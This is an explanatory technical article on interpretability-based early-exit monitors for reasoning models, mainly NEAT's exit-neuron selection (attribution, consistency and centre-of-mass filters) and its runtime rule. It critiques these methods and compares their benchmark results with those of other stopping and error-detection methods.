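The correction has to account for the curvature of everything downstream of the component. This full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own nonlinearity and almost uncorrelated with it, so correcting for the local nonlinearity alone made the estimates much worse. Correcting for the full curvature reduced the error by 72% to 90% for attention heads, but by only 2% to 7% for neurons read after the nonlinearity. Zhang and Wang attribute the small gain to the nearly linear effect of these activations. Reading neurons after the nonlinearity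 therefore avoids much of the error from curvature, and Kramár and colleagues read them there for that reason.

Zhang and Wang also compute a warning score by dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate. The score is 0.47 in the worked example. In Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the attention heads and neurons whose estimates were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

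### Checking a shortlist

Exact measurements of some neurons can also correct the estimates for others. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that a few components account for most of the error and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. They measured a small set exactly and used the errors in that set to adjust the remaining estimates.

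Exact checks take little compute for a monitor because the final selection is small. Suppose someone wants to know how each of 100 shortlisted neurons affects the end-of-thinking token at one step in each of 20 calibration problems. If the program stores the model's computations for the earlier tokens, each ablation takes about as much compute as generating one token. The full check takes 2,000 ablations, which is fewer than the 2,198 tokens that the model in the geometry example generated for a single answer without a monitor.

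## How a neuron's activity over time becomes a signal

An attribution score taken at the end-of-thinking token measures a neuron's effect at a single step. The model may have written thousands of tokens before that step, and the score doesn't reflect the neuron's activity on them. A neuron that promotes stopping at the last step may have been just as active at the first, in which case its activity doesn't help decide when to stop. Checking this requires the neuron's activation trajectory, the sequence of its activations over the whole generated text.

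NEAT, the early-exit monitor from the geometry example, uses trajectories to select its neurons and then compares single readings with a stored pattern. Liu and colleagues published it in the *Findings of the ACL* in July 2026. The formulas and settings below come from the preprint.

### Selecting the neurons

Liu and colleagues take 20 problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and have the model solve each one by greedy decoding, always writing the most probable token. For each problem, they select as candidates the 300 neurons with the highest log-probability increase at the stopping step, where the model writes the end-of-thinking token.

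A consistency filter then keeps only the neurons that are candidates on at least 60% of the problems, or 12 of the 20. This removes neurons that promote stopping only in connection with something specific to one problem. It also limits the selection to at most 500 neurons, because the 20 problems supply 6,000 candidate places and each surviving neuron occupies at least 12 of them. The actual number varies by model.

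The last filter concerns where in the trace the neuron is active. For a trace of $T$ tokens with activations $c^{(1)}, \dots, c^{(T)}$, the centre of mass is

$$\mu_{\mathrm{com}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\,\frac{c^{(t)}}{\lVert \mathbf{c}\rVert_1}$$

where $\lVert \mathbf{c}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute activations. If no activation is negative, this is the average position of the neuron's activity, expressed as a fraction of the trace. Activations of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8 add up to 10, and their average position is (3 × 1 + 4 × 1 + 5 × 8)/10, or 4.7. Dividing by 5 gives a centre of mass of 0.94. A neuron with constant activity has a centre just above 0.5 in a long trace. (In a trace of only five tokens it would be 0.6.) To pass, a neuron needs an average centre of at least 0.6 over the calibration problems.

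Liu and colleagues also define an activation entropy, which measures how widely the activity is spread:

$$H(\mathbf{c}) = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t, \qquad p_t = \frac{c^{(t)}}{\lVert \mathbf{c}\rVert_1}$$

For the same five activations, the shares are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the entropy is 0.64. Constant activity over five tokens gives 1.61, the maximum. Entropy ignores order, so 8, 1, 1, 0, 0 also gives 0.64, although its centre of mass is only 0.26.

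The paper describes exit neurons as having a high centre of mass and low entropy but, going by the formulas, it doesn't use entropy to select them. The printed selection rule contains only the consistency and centre-of-mass conditions, and the list of settings has no entropy threshold.

### The rule during generation

The stored pattern, or reference pattern $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, holds each chosen neuron's average activation at the stopping step. At every token of a new solution, the program compares the neurons' current activations $a_t$ with it in two ways:

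$$\rho_t = \frac{a_t \cdot \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\lVert a_t\rVert_2\,\lVert \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert_2}, \qquad \phi_t = \frac{\lVert a_t\rVert_2}{\lVert \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert_2}$$

The cosine similarity $\rho_t$ compares the proportions between the neurons in the two vectors, and $\phi_t$ compares the vectors' overall size. Both actions require a relative size $\phi_t$ above 0.2, in addition to the similarity thresholds from the geometry example. The program ends the reasoning by adding the end-of-thinking token, and the model then writes its answer. The program blocks words that express doubt by setting the logits of "Wait", "Hmm", "But", "Alternatively" and "However" to minus infinity for that step.

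| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Calibration problems | 20 |
| Candidate neurons per problem | 300 |
| Share of problems on which a neuron must be a candidate | at least 0.6 |
| Average centre of mass | at least 0.6 |
| Similarity for ending the reasoning | above 0.6 |
| Similarity for blocking words | above 0.4, up to 0.6 |
| Relative size for either action | above 0.2 |

Suppose three exit neurons have the reference pattern (4, 2, 4), which has a magnitude of 6. A reading of (1, 2, 0) has a similarity of 0.596 and a relative size of 0.37, so the program blocks the doubting words. At the next token, the reading is (2, 1, 1), with a similarity of 0.95 and a relative size of 0.41, and the reasoning ends.

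Cosine similarity ignores scale, so the size condition is important, but its threshold of 0.2 is low. A reading of (1, 0.5, 1) has a similarity of exactly 1 and a relative size of 0.25, so the program would end the reasoning even though every neuron is at only a quarter of the strength it usually has at the end of a solution.

The similarity can also depend mostly on one neuron. If one of ten neurons has a reference value of 10 and the other nine have 1, a reading in which only the large neuron is active has a similarity of 0.96. Dividing each neuron's activation by its usual spread before comparing would prevent this, but NEAT's formulas have no such step. In tests on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy stayed about the same over a wide range of neuron counts. Liu and colleagues attribute this to weaker signals from lower-ranked neurons. The stable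 accuracy would fit a similarity that depends mostly on a few large neurons, but it would also fit a group whose members all carry the same information.

The similarity can be well above zero even when the activations are unrelated to the reference pattern. If the activations are all positive and their average equals their standard deviation, the similarity is around 0.5, which is already high enough to trigger word blocking. The thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 are therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of similarities at ordinary tokens in the middle of a solution, which will differ between models.

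### What the centre of mass measures

Under the formula, several kinds of neuron, described below, can pass the 0.6 threshold even if they have nothing to do with the end of reasoning. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of their neurons behave like this.

A neuron whose activation rises in a straight line from zero has a centre of mass of about 0.67 in a long trace. A steady rise from 1 at the first token to 4 at the last gives 0.6, and so does a neuron that is off for the first fifth of the trace and constantly on after that. A monitor could hardly use the neuron that switches on to find the end of the reasoning, since its activation is the same at 25% of the trace as at 100%.

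The filter can also reject a neuron that would be ideal for the purpose. Suppose a neuron's activation stays at 0.1 throughout a 3,000-token trace, then jumps to 8 at the final token. The background activity adds up to 300 and the jump adds 8, so the centre of mass is 0.51 and the neuron fails. To reach 0.6, the final burst would have to total about 75, a quarter of the background activity. The measure therefore favours slow increases over brief spikes, and more so as traces get longer.

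An entropy threshold would exclude the slow increases. Over 3,000 tokens, constant activity has an entropy of 8.01 and a linear rise has 7.81, while constant activity over only the last 100 tokens has 4.61. But the maximum entropy grows with the length of the trace, so a fixed threshold would not be equally strict for long and short solutions. The threshold would also exclude the neuron with the background of 0.1. Subtracting each neuron's typical activation first would solve the background problem for both measures.

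NEAT's neurons may still be well chosen. They have also passed the attribution test on at least 12 problems, and a neuron that merely drifts upwards may rarely be among the 300 strongest promoters of the end-of-thinking token. The paper's ablations vary the number of neurons and the two interventions but never remove the centre-of-mass filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

### Negative activations

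Both trajectory measures treat a neuron's activations as shares of a total. This only makes sense if none of the activations is negative, but many are negative in the gated models that Liu and colleagues test.

A neuron with activations of 0, 0, −1, −1 and −8 can have an output vector that points away from the end-of-thinking token. Its negative activations then raise the token's probability, so the neuron gets a positive attribution score and can become a candidate. But its centre of mass is −0.94, so the filter removes it. Its entropy is undefined because calculating it would require the logarithm of a negative number.

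The sign in this example is arbitrary because, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, reversing both the input vector and the output vector of a gated neuron leaves its behaviour unchanged. The reversed version of this neuron has activations of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8 and passes with 0.94. Applying the formula literally therefore keeps the reversed version and discards the original, even though both do the same thing.

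Negative values can only lower the centre of mass, so they cause wrong exclusions but not wrong inclusions. The program may take absolute values or set negative ones to zero before applying the formula, but the preprint doesn't mention either step or link to code that would show it. The simplest fix would be to multiply each trajectory by the sign of the neuron's activation at the stopping step, so that activity with that sign always counts as positive. The runtime rule needs no fix because cosine similarity works with negative numbers.

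### Progress or position

Late in a solution, the model is closer to its answer, but it has also written more text. A neuron that responds to the amount of text would seem to track progress on the calibration problems, and a monitor using it would then stop the model too early on harder ones. The centre of mass can't detect this problem, called the position confound, because the centre of mass is a measure of position.

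Neurons of this sort exist. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for them in OPT, an older family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either at zero or active. They recorded how often each neuron was active at each of 2,048 positions in encyclopaedia articles, mathematics problems and code, and computed the mutual information between activity and position:

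$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[f_i \log\frac{f_i}{f} + (1-f_i)\log\frac{1-f_i}{1-f}\right]$$

Here $f_i$ is how often the neuron is active at position $i$, and $f$ is how often it is active overall. The result is zero if the neuron is equally likely to be active at every position. Voita and colleagues called a neuron positional if the result exceeded 0.05. The neuron that switches on after the first fifth of the text gets 0.50 with natural logarithms.

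Some of the neurons Voita and colleagues found in OPT models were active only beyond a certain position, whatever the text was about. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons together covered the whole range of positions, each responding to a different part. Larger models had no such finely divided sets and relied less on absolute position. OPT adds an explicit position code to every token, but this doesn't fully explain these neurons, because a small model the researchers trained without the code still learned neurons that separate earlier positions from later ones.

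These texts were shorter than most reasoning traces. The method also doesn't carry over directly to current models, because gated neurons almost never have an activation of exactly zero. A neuron that is always active but whose activation rises steadily would have a mutual information of zero, so a test on exit neurons would have to use the size of the activation rather than just whether it is zero.

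More recent evidence for reasoning models comes from whole hidden states rather than single neurons. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict which tenth of a reasoning trace a token came from. On Qwen3-4B, one of the models that NEAT was tested on, the best probe was right 35.9% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which they excluded from the training data, it was right 21.2% of the time. For a smaller model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, accuracy fell from 30.7% to 13.1%. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues caution that such probes may partly pick up token position and the expected length of the solution, and the drop on long traces is consistent with this.

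NEAT can't just be a token counter set to the length of its calibration solutions. With the monitor running, the 7-billion-parameter model still wrote 8,321 tokens on average on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems. That is more than twice the 3,743 it writes without a monitor on MATH500, which resembles the calibration problems. NEAT could still depend on position to a lesser degree. The most direct check would be to compare it with a rule that ends every solution at a fixed length, chosen on the same 20 problems, but Liu and colleagues don't make this comparison.

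Such simple rules can be hard to outperform. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil and Belkhiter (2026) tried to find the step where solutions by reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters go wrong. No single probe they tested located this step more accurately than a rule based only on the length of the trace. On the smaller model, a probe trained specifically to predict the failing step didn't outperform that rule in any of ten runs.

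Position doesn't explain everything, though. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes on hidden states to recognise which operation a model was carrying out, such as extracting information or giving the final answer. It compared them with classifiers that received only the relative position, divided into 50 intervals. Position alone was informative, but the probes did better for every operation in all three models. The paper also tested the probes separately within each fifth of the trace, where differences in position are small. The same test could be used on exit neurons, to check whether the similarity distinguishes solutions that have reached the answer from those that haven't when the tokens come from the same part of a trace.

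Another way to control for length is to compare different solutions after the same number of tokens. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 64 solutions per problem on AIME24, counting the distinct neurons that had been active so far. At the same token count, correct solutions had activated fewer neurons than incorrect ones.

### Activity that comes in bursts

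A single average per trace also hides how quickly activations change. In *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared MLP activations on 160 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response was long, correct and self-correcting, and the other was short and wrong. More than half of the activations that differed strongly were in the last layer. They then tracked the activation that differed most while models solved mathematics problems. It was close to zero most of the time and hardly changed around ordinary words such as "the", but it rose sharply at the word "wait" and then faded.

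For activations in Qwen2.5-7B, they fitted the decline with the curve

$$f(t) = 0.17 - 0.033\,\log(t - 0.997)$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens since "wait". With natural logarithms, the value is 0.36 at the first token, 0.17 at the second and 0.10 at the tenth. The evidence for the shape is thin, since Zhao and colleagues inspected only a few questions and show one of them. But if many neurons behave like this, a monitor's reading can halve from one token to the next. A neuron tied to "wait" could also have a late centre of mass simply because models do much of their rechecking late in a solution, and it would then be a sign of continued checking. Only the attribution step stands in the way of selecting it.

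A model's tendency to stop reasoning varies in a similar way. *SyncThink* (2026) tracked how the end-of-thinking token ranked among all candidates for the next token. The token rose in rank when the model seemed to have finished part of a problem and fell when the model started to verify or backtrack. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, stopping the model after 60% of its reasoning reduced accuracy only slightly, but the token still ranked around 1,000th at that point and reached first place only at the end.

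NEAT takes its reference pattern from the moment the model stops thinking, which may be long after it has found the answer. Neurons that promote the end-of-thinking token should match this pattern closely only during their final rise in activation, when few tokens are left to save. This would explain why the exit rule saved less than 4% of the tokens on MATH500 at a threshold of 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 accepts a partial match, which may also occur when the model has finished only one part of a problem.

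NEAT acts on the first token that meets its conditions, whereas *NEX* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) smooths the signal first. It divides a trace into blocks of 32 tokens and counts the neurons that become active for the first time in each block. This count falls over the trace because fewer unused neurons remain, so *NEX* fits a curve to the decline and subtracts it. A two-state statistical model then labels each block as exploring new ideas or working out existing ones, with a built-in 95% probability that the next block stays in the same state. Human annotators, who judged by the wording of the text, agreed with the labels for 89.6% of 2,858 stretches.

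NEX fits its curve to the complete trace, so it can't run in this form while the model is still writing. A runtime monitor could use similar smoothing, for example by ending the reasoning only once the similarity has stayed above the threshold for 32 tokens in a row. That would delay each exit by 31 tokens, compared with the roughly 800 tokens per problem that NEAT saves on MATH500 with the 7-billion-parameter model.

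## What monitors of reasoning have achieved

NEAT's saving of roughly 800 tokens per problem on MATH500 is typical of its results elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using four benchmarks: MATH500, AIME24, AMC23 (40 problems from an easier competition) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). They averaged the results of three runs of each test. Responses became 22% to 28% shorter, depending on the model, and accuracy hardly changed on five of the six models.

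| Model | Accuracy, no monitor | Accuracy, NEAT | Token saving, NEAT | Accuracy, CGRS | Token saving, CGRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.6% | 55.0% | 22.8% | 48.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.6% | 74.0% | 24.2% | 72.5% | 37.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 71.2% | 71.7% | 22.0% | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0% | 66.1% | 23.3% | 64.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 75.6% | 23.0% | 75.8% | 29.5% |
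| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 28.2% | 80.8% | 25.4% |

These averages give all four benchmarks equal weight, so the 30 problems of AIME24 count as much as the 500 of MATH500. One more correct answer on AIME24 adds 3.3 points to its score in a single run, or 1.1 points to the average of three runs. Qwen3-14B's AIME24 score rose from 68.9% to 70.0%, which is one more correct answer in 90 attempts and accounts for more than half of the model's overall gain. Differences of half a point or less in the table therefore mean very little.

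The fall on the smallest model is larger. Most of the fall comes from five fewer correct answers in the 90 attempts at AIME24, but the model also lost 2.1 points on MATH500, where a change of that size is less likely to be due to chance. The printed average for this model is 55.0%, although the four scores used to calculate it average 55.4%.

Like NEAT, CGRS blocks words such as "Wait", but it decides when to do so by asking the model for a trial answer and measuring the model's confidence in it. On Qwen3-8B, CGRS was slightly more accurate than NEAT and saved more tokens, but on the 1.5-billion-parameter model it lost nine points of accuracy. NEAT's clearest advantage is in running time. On AIME24, with three Qwen3 models on a single GPU, NEAT reduced the time per question by about 21% to 23%, while CGRS increased it by 41% to 63% because the trial answers need extra computation. NEAT's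 time savings are about as large as its token savings, so reading the neurons seems to take very little time.

Another method, DEER, ends the reasoning when the model is confident in a trial answer. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) introduced it. When Liu and colleagues ran it as a baseline on Qwen3-8B, it saved 41.7% of the tokens, but accuracy on AIME24 dropped from 61.1% to 45.6%.

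Such baseline figures depend heavily on the set-up. Liu and colleagues report that Dynasor, which stops when successive trial answers agree, scored 22.2% on GPQA Diamond with the 7-billion-parameter model, below the 25% that guessing would give. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, got 39.4% with the same method, model and questions.

### Controls of different lengths

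Liu and colleagues also compared NEAT with other stopping signals, using the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500. The table below lists these controls and partial versions of NEAT in order of response length.

| Signal or version | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning skipped | 1,173 | 80.9% |
| Similarity of the last layer's hidden state | 1,301 | 80.6% |
| Random neurons | 1,562 | 77.8% |
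| Probe on hidden states | 1,855 | 82.0% |
| NEAT, exit only, threshold 0.4 | 2,287 | 87.2% |
| Higher logit for the end-of-thinking token | 2,373 | 88.8% |
| Most active neurons | 2,458 | 88.8% |
| NEAT, word blocking only, threshold 0.2 | 2,763 | 89.6% |
| Words of doubt always blocked | 2,829 | 87.8% |
| Confidence in a trial answer (CGRS) | 2,844 | 92.0% |
| NEAT, complete | 2,914 | 92.2% |
| NEAT, word blocking only, threshold 0.4 | 3,058 | 93.2% |
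| NEAT, exit only, threshold 0.6 | 3,232 | 92.6% |
| No monitor | 3,743 | 92.2% |

NEAT is 3.4 points more accurate than a monitor that uses the most active neurons, but it also lets the model write 456 more tokens. A fairer comparison would use the same length for both. Linear interpolation between NEAT's two nearest exit-only results gives an accuracy of 88.2% at 2,458 tokens, where the most active neurons reached 88.8%. NEAT's real curve might lie somewhat above that line, and 0.6 points is three problems in 500. Still, the data don't show that selecting neurons by attribution and timing works better than taking the most active ones.

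The exit-only version is the right comparison if the neuron controls did not block words, and Liu and colleagues mention only an exit threshold for those controls.

The random neurons came from the same layers as NEAT's neurons and were equal in number. They did worse than skipping the reasoning, even though the responses were longer, so the stops clearly came at bad moments. But Liu and colleagues kept NEAT's threshold of 0.6 for the random neurons, which may reach this similarity on ordinary text. A higher threshold would have let the model reason for longer and would probably have raised accuracy. The two hidden-state controls have the same weakness, since Liu and colleagues report each at only one threshold, where it stops the model very early.

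The best evidence for NEAT's neurons in this table comes from word blocking. Blocking words of doubt throughout the solution scored 87.8% using 2,829 tokens. Blocking them only when the neurons' similarity was above 0.2 scored 89.6% with slightly fewer tokens. The neurons therefore seem to indicate when doubt is unnecessary, though the two versions may not block exactly the same words, and no test used random neurons to control the blocking.

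At the default threshold, word blocking alone saves 685 of the 829 tokens that the complete NEAT monitor saves. Adding the exit rule saves the other 144 but lowers accuracy by one point. After a wrongly blocked "Wait", the model can still notice a mistake later, which it cannot do after a wrong exit because its reasoning has ended.

### The end-of-thinking token's own probability

NEAT's neurons raise the logit of the end-of-thinking token, so one could monitor that token's probability directly, without a set of problems for calibration. This would be the most informative control for NEAT, but Liu and colleagues didn't include it. Their nearest control raises the token's logit, a method from *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025). With random sampling, a higher logit makes the model more likely to stop at every token, including in the middle of a calculation.

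Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, tested a threshold on the probability itself. At the end of each sentence, their program compares the end-of-thinking token $e$ with the most probable other token $y^\star$, and ends the reasoning if

$$\log \frac{p(y^\star)}{p(e)} \le \tau$$

For the 7-billion-parameter model, they set $\tau$ to 0.1, so the end-of-thinking token must be at least 90% as probable as the most probable other token. They proved that this is equivalent to adding a positive constant to the end-of-thinking token's logit at sentence ends and always choosing the most probable token there.

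On MATH500, this rule saved 23.2% of the thinking tokens, and accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.0%. On AIME24 it saved 25.0%, and accuracy fell from 49.5% to 45.2%. Song and colleagues averaged the AIME24 results over 32 runs, so one correct answer changes the accuracy by only 0.1 points. With the same model, NEAT saved 22% on each benchmark without losing accuracy.

This favours NEAT, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the neurons. Most of NEAT's saving comes from word blocking, which Song and colleagues don't use. Song and colleagues' percentages also count only the reasoning, while Liu and colleagues count the whole response. A fairer test would pair both signals with the same action, on the same model, and compare accuracy at several lengths. If the neurons did better, they would contain information about the state of the solution that hasn't yet reached the model's output; otherwise,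 their activity would be little more than an indirect reading of the end-of-thinking token's logit.

Another missing test is to switch the exit neurons off and see whether the model reasons well past its usual stopping point or stops as usual. This would show whether the neurons help to end the reasoning or only accompany its end. Without this test, the evidence for their causal role is limited to an estimate of their direct effect at a single step.

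### Near the end or already right

NEAT takes its reference pattern from the moment a model stops reasoning. Models stop after wrong solutions as well as right ones, and Liu and colleagues don't mention removing the wrong ones from the calibration set, so a match with the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that the answer is right. Models also tend to stop late. Min and colleagues found that five reasoning models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after reaching their final answer.

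Accuracy and token counts don't show whether a monitor detects a correct answer or only the approaching end of the reasoning. If the model has settled on a wrong answer, ending its reasoning saves tokens without lowering accuracy. The exit then counts as a success, though it would mislead anyone who took it as a sign that the answer was correct.

Liu and colleagues don't report an AUROC or any other measure of how well NEAT detects a correct answer. Researchers could test this directly by cutting solutions off at many points and making the model answer at each one. They would then check whether the neurons' similarity is higher where the answer is right, comparing only points equally far into their solutions.

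Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut solutions in this way to see how much an ideal monitor could save. They took 16 solutions per question from each of six models and generated 16 answers at every cut. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH500, 82.4% of the thinking tokens came after the accuracy of these answers had peaked, and by the end accuracy was 2.8 points below the peak.

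No real monitor could match this saving, which is much larger than NEAT's 22%. Guan and colleagues found each peak in hindsight, using the correct answers, and the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. They also let the model write up to 4,096 tokens after each cut, so it could keep reasoning in its answer, but their figure counts only the thinking tokens before the cut.

A model can also reach a correct answer partway through its reasoning and then lose it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, cut solutions at random points and generated eight answers from each point. Later answers were right more often on average, but some solutions went from right to wrong more often than random variation between answers would explain. A monitor that stops the reasoning at a fixed distance from its usual end would miss some of these correct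 answers.

### Learning when to stop from hidden states

Some monitors are trained to predict whether stopping now would give the right answer. To build LYNX, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems from MATH and cut each solution wherever the model wrote "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". They made the model answer there and labelled the cut as safe if the answer was correct. They then trained a small probe to predict this label from the hidden states of three layers. During generation, the probe gives a score at each of these words, and the program ends the reasoning if the score is high enough.

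In one problem, the model must work out how much fibre a robe needs if it takes two bolts of blue and half as much white. At the model's first "Hmm", before it has calculated anything, the score is 0.84 and the reasoning continues. At "Wait", just after the model has added 2 and 1, the score is close to 1 and the program stops the reasoning. The response is 258 tokens long, compared with 1,105 without the monitor.

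Akgül and colleagues tested several confidence settings, which makes the trade-off between length and accuracy much easier to see than in NEAT's controls. These are their results on MATH500:

| Confidence setting | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accuracy | Tokens | QwQ-32B, accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 68.0% | 6,091 | 91.0% | 3,945 |
| 0.97 | 74.6% | 4,511 | 91.4% | 3,379 |
| 0.95 | 76.2% | 3,930 | 90.8% | 3,061 |
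| 0.90 | 75.8% | 3,213 | 89.0% | 2,816 |
| 0.80 | 70.2% | 2,427 | 87.0% | 2,511 |
| 0.70 | 60.2% | 1,670 | 79.8% | 1,968 |

The small model gains up to 8.2 points. Akgül and colleagues give the gain as 12 points, but that figure is the relative change. Part of the gain probably comes from a low baseline. Without a monitor, the same model scored 84.8% in Liu and colleagues' tests, which used random sampling. Akgül and colleagues instead always chose the most probable token and limited each solution to 13,000 tokens. Models that decode this way can get stuck in loops, and a monitor that breaks a loop can let the model reach an answer when it otherwise would have given none. Akgül and colleagues show one such case.

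QwQ-32B, a much stronger model, has less to gain. On AIME24, the most cautious setting saved 12% but lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 66.7%, a loss of one problem out of 30. A setting of 0.95 saved 19% and lowered accuracy to 63.3%, a loss of two problems.

The confidence settings come from conformal prediction, a method that uses held-out examples to guarantee a limit on some error rate. The formula Akgül and colleagues give sets the threshold so that most safe stopping points pass, but it doesn't limit how many unsafe ones also pass, so it doesn't guarantee the limit on wrong exits that they describe. As printed, the formula also makes the monitor exit more readily at higher confidence settings. The results show the opposite, so the program probably applies a different rule. Any guarantee would also require new problems to resemble the calibration problems, and Akgül and colleagues acknowledge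 that they lose the guarantee when they reuse one threshold across benchmarks.

Other trained detectors did badly in an independent comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, who tested ten early-stopping methods on five models. They recorded each model's reasoning once, then applied every method to the same text to see where it would stop. On mathematics and science questions, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters got 74.9% right with full reasoning and 29.7% with none. Two detectors that read hidden states, which the team retrained on competition mathematics, reduced its accuracy to 55.3% and 28.6%. With DEER, which needs no training, accuracy was 71.5%. No method was best on every model, and most failures came from stopping too early.

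The comparison includes neither LYNX nor any monitor of individual neurons. Its design could test NEAT's exit rule but not NEAT's word blocking, because blocking words changes the text that follows. Min and colleagues mention exit neurons as a possible signal but don't test them. The methods Guan and colleagues ran on their benchmark don't use neurons. So the evidence for NEAT still comes from the people who built it.

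Nguyen and colleagues also found that a forced exit doesn't always end the reasoning. When they stopped Qwen3.5-4B early, it seemed to continue reasoning in its answer almost half the time, judging by words such as "wait" and by new thinking markers. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, almost never did. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues made R1-Distill-Llama-8B skip its reasoning on AIME24, it wrote 11,242 tokens on average, more than the 10,585 it wrote normally. Counting only thinking tokens can therefore overstate the savings. NEAT's figures avoid this problem because they include the answer.

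### Neurons and reasoning errors

Neuron monitors can also look for mistakes in reasoning. In *NeuReasoner*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cover three types of failure: a wrong step, going back and forth between similar attempts, and thinking too long about an easy question. For each type they select a group of units in the model's middle layer, and they call the combined groups a "Mixture of Neurons". They also count attention heads as neurons, and the group for going back and forth consists mostly of heads.

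Dong and colleagues find the units for wrong steps by estimating how much each unit contributes to every token of a wrong step and keeping those that rank near the top throughout. This selection doesn't compare wrong steps with correct ones, so a unit that contributes strongly to almost any text would pass. They link the units to errors in the next stage by comparing the units' activity in failed and successful reasoning, using GPT-5 to identify the failures.

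The detectors use the pattern of fluctuation in each unit's activity over the last few reasoning steps. Dong and colleagues take absolute activations, subtract their average, and use a Fourier transform to split what remains into slow and fast oscillations. If $P(f)$ is the strength of the oscillation at frequency $f$, one of the measures is the share that belongs to the upper half of the frequencies:

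$$r_{\mathrm{HF}} = \frac{\sum_{f\ \mathrm{high}} P(f)}{\sum_f P(f)}$$

An activation that alternates between 1 and 3 from token to token has a share of 1, and one that drifts slowly upwards has a share near 0. Wrong steps tend to come with sharp spikes, which raise this share, while repeated attempts produce a regular rhythm. Small neural networks learn to recognise these patterns. When one detects a wrong step or repeated attempts, the program inserts a special token. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the model to respond to this token by diagnosing the problem and correcting it. On easy questions, the program inserts a sentence that ends the thinking.

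Across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 7.8 points, and the number of tokens fell by 20% to 63%. The largest gain was on 30 competition problems, where an 8-billion-parameter model went from 28.9% to 36.7%. Dong and colleagues also report this as a gain of 27%, which is the relative change. They removed the detectors one at a time to find out what each contributes. These are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on MATH500:

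| Version | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.3% | 2,337 |
| No detectors | 93.5% | 2,469 |
| No detector for wrong steps | 94.5% | 1,412 |
| No detector for repeated attempts | 94.7% | 1,434 |
| No detector for easy questions | 95.8% | 2,389 |
| All three detectors | 96.3% | 1,318 |

Without the detectors, the system does about as well as the original model, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the improvement. Almost all the token savings depend on the detector for easy questions, which decides from the first few steps. This detector works more like an initial test of difficulty than a monitor that follows the reasoning to its end.

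The two error detectors account for most of the gain in accuracy, but this doesn't show that they recognise errors. A model trained to diagnose and correct its work might also improve if the program inserted the special token at random. Dong and colleagues don't compare their detectors with random or regularly spaced insertions, or with detectors that read randomly chosen neurons, and their main results don't include how often the detectors are right.

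## Neurons that cause a behaviour and neurons that predict it

NEAT selects neurons partly because they make the model more likely to produce the end-of-thinking token. Most other neuron monitors select neurons whose activity differs between outcomes, such as right and wrong answers, regardless of how those neurons affect the output. The two approaches can pick different neurons, because a neuron's effect on a behaviour doesn't determine how well its activity predicts that behaviour.

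Suppose a reasoning model is either still working or has finished. Neuron A has an activation of about 3 in both states, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the end-of-thinking token's logit. Removing the neuron therefore lowers that logit by about 1.5, but its AUROC for distinguishing the two states is 0.5. Neuron B averages 0.1 while the model is working and 0.2 once it has finished, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each state. Its AUROC is almost 1, but removing it changes nothing if its output vector has no influence on later computation.

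Doubling the length of a neuron's output vector doubles its direct effect on every logit, but it doesn't make the neuron a better or worse detector. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict wrong answers to medical questions. One version used only each neuron's gate value, and the other used each neuron's full contribution to the layer's output. The two versions' AUROCs were within 0.003 of each other almost everywhere.

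### The four combinations

| | Predicts the state | Doesn't predict it |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes the behaviour** | The truth-verdict neuron in Llama 3 8B Instruct | Entropy neurons, as signs that reasoning has finished |
| **Doesn't change it** | Hallucination neurons in some tests | Small random sets of neurons |

The truth-verdict neuron is the layer 18 neuron that Ahmad and colleagues studied. Its activation differs between true and false statements and strongly affects the verdict.

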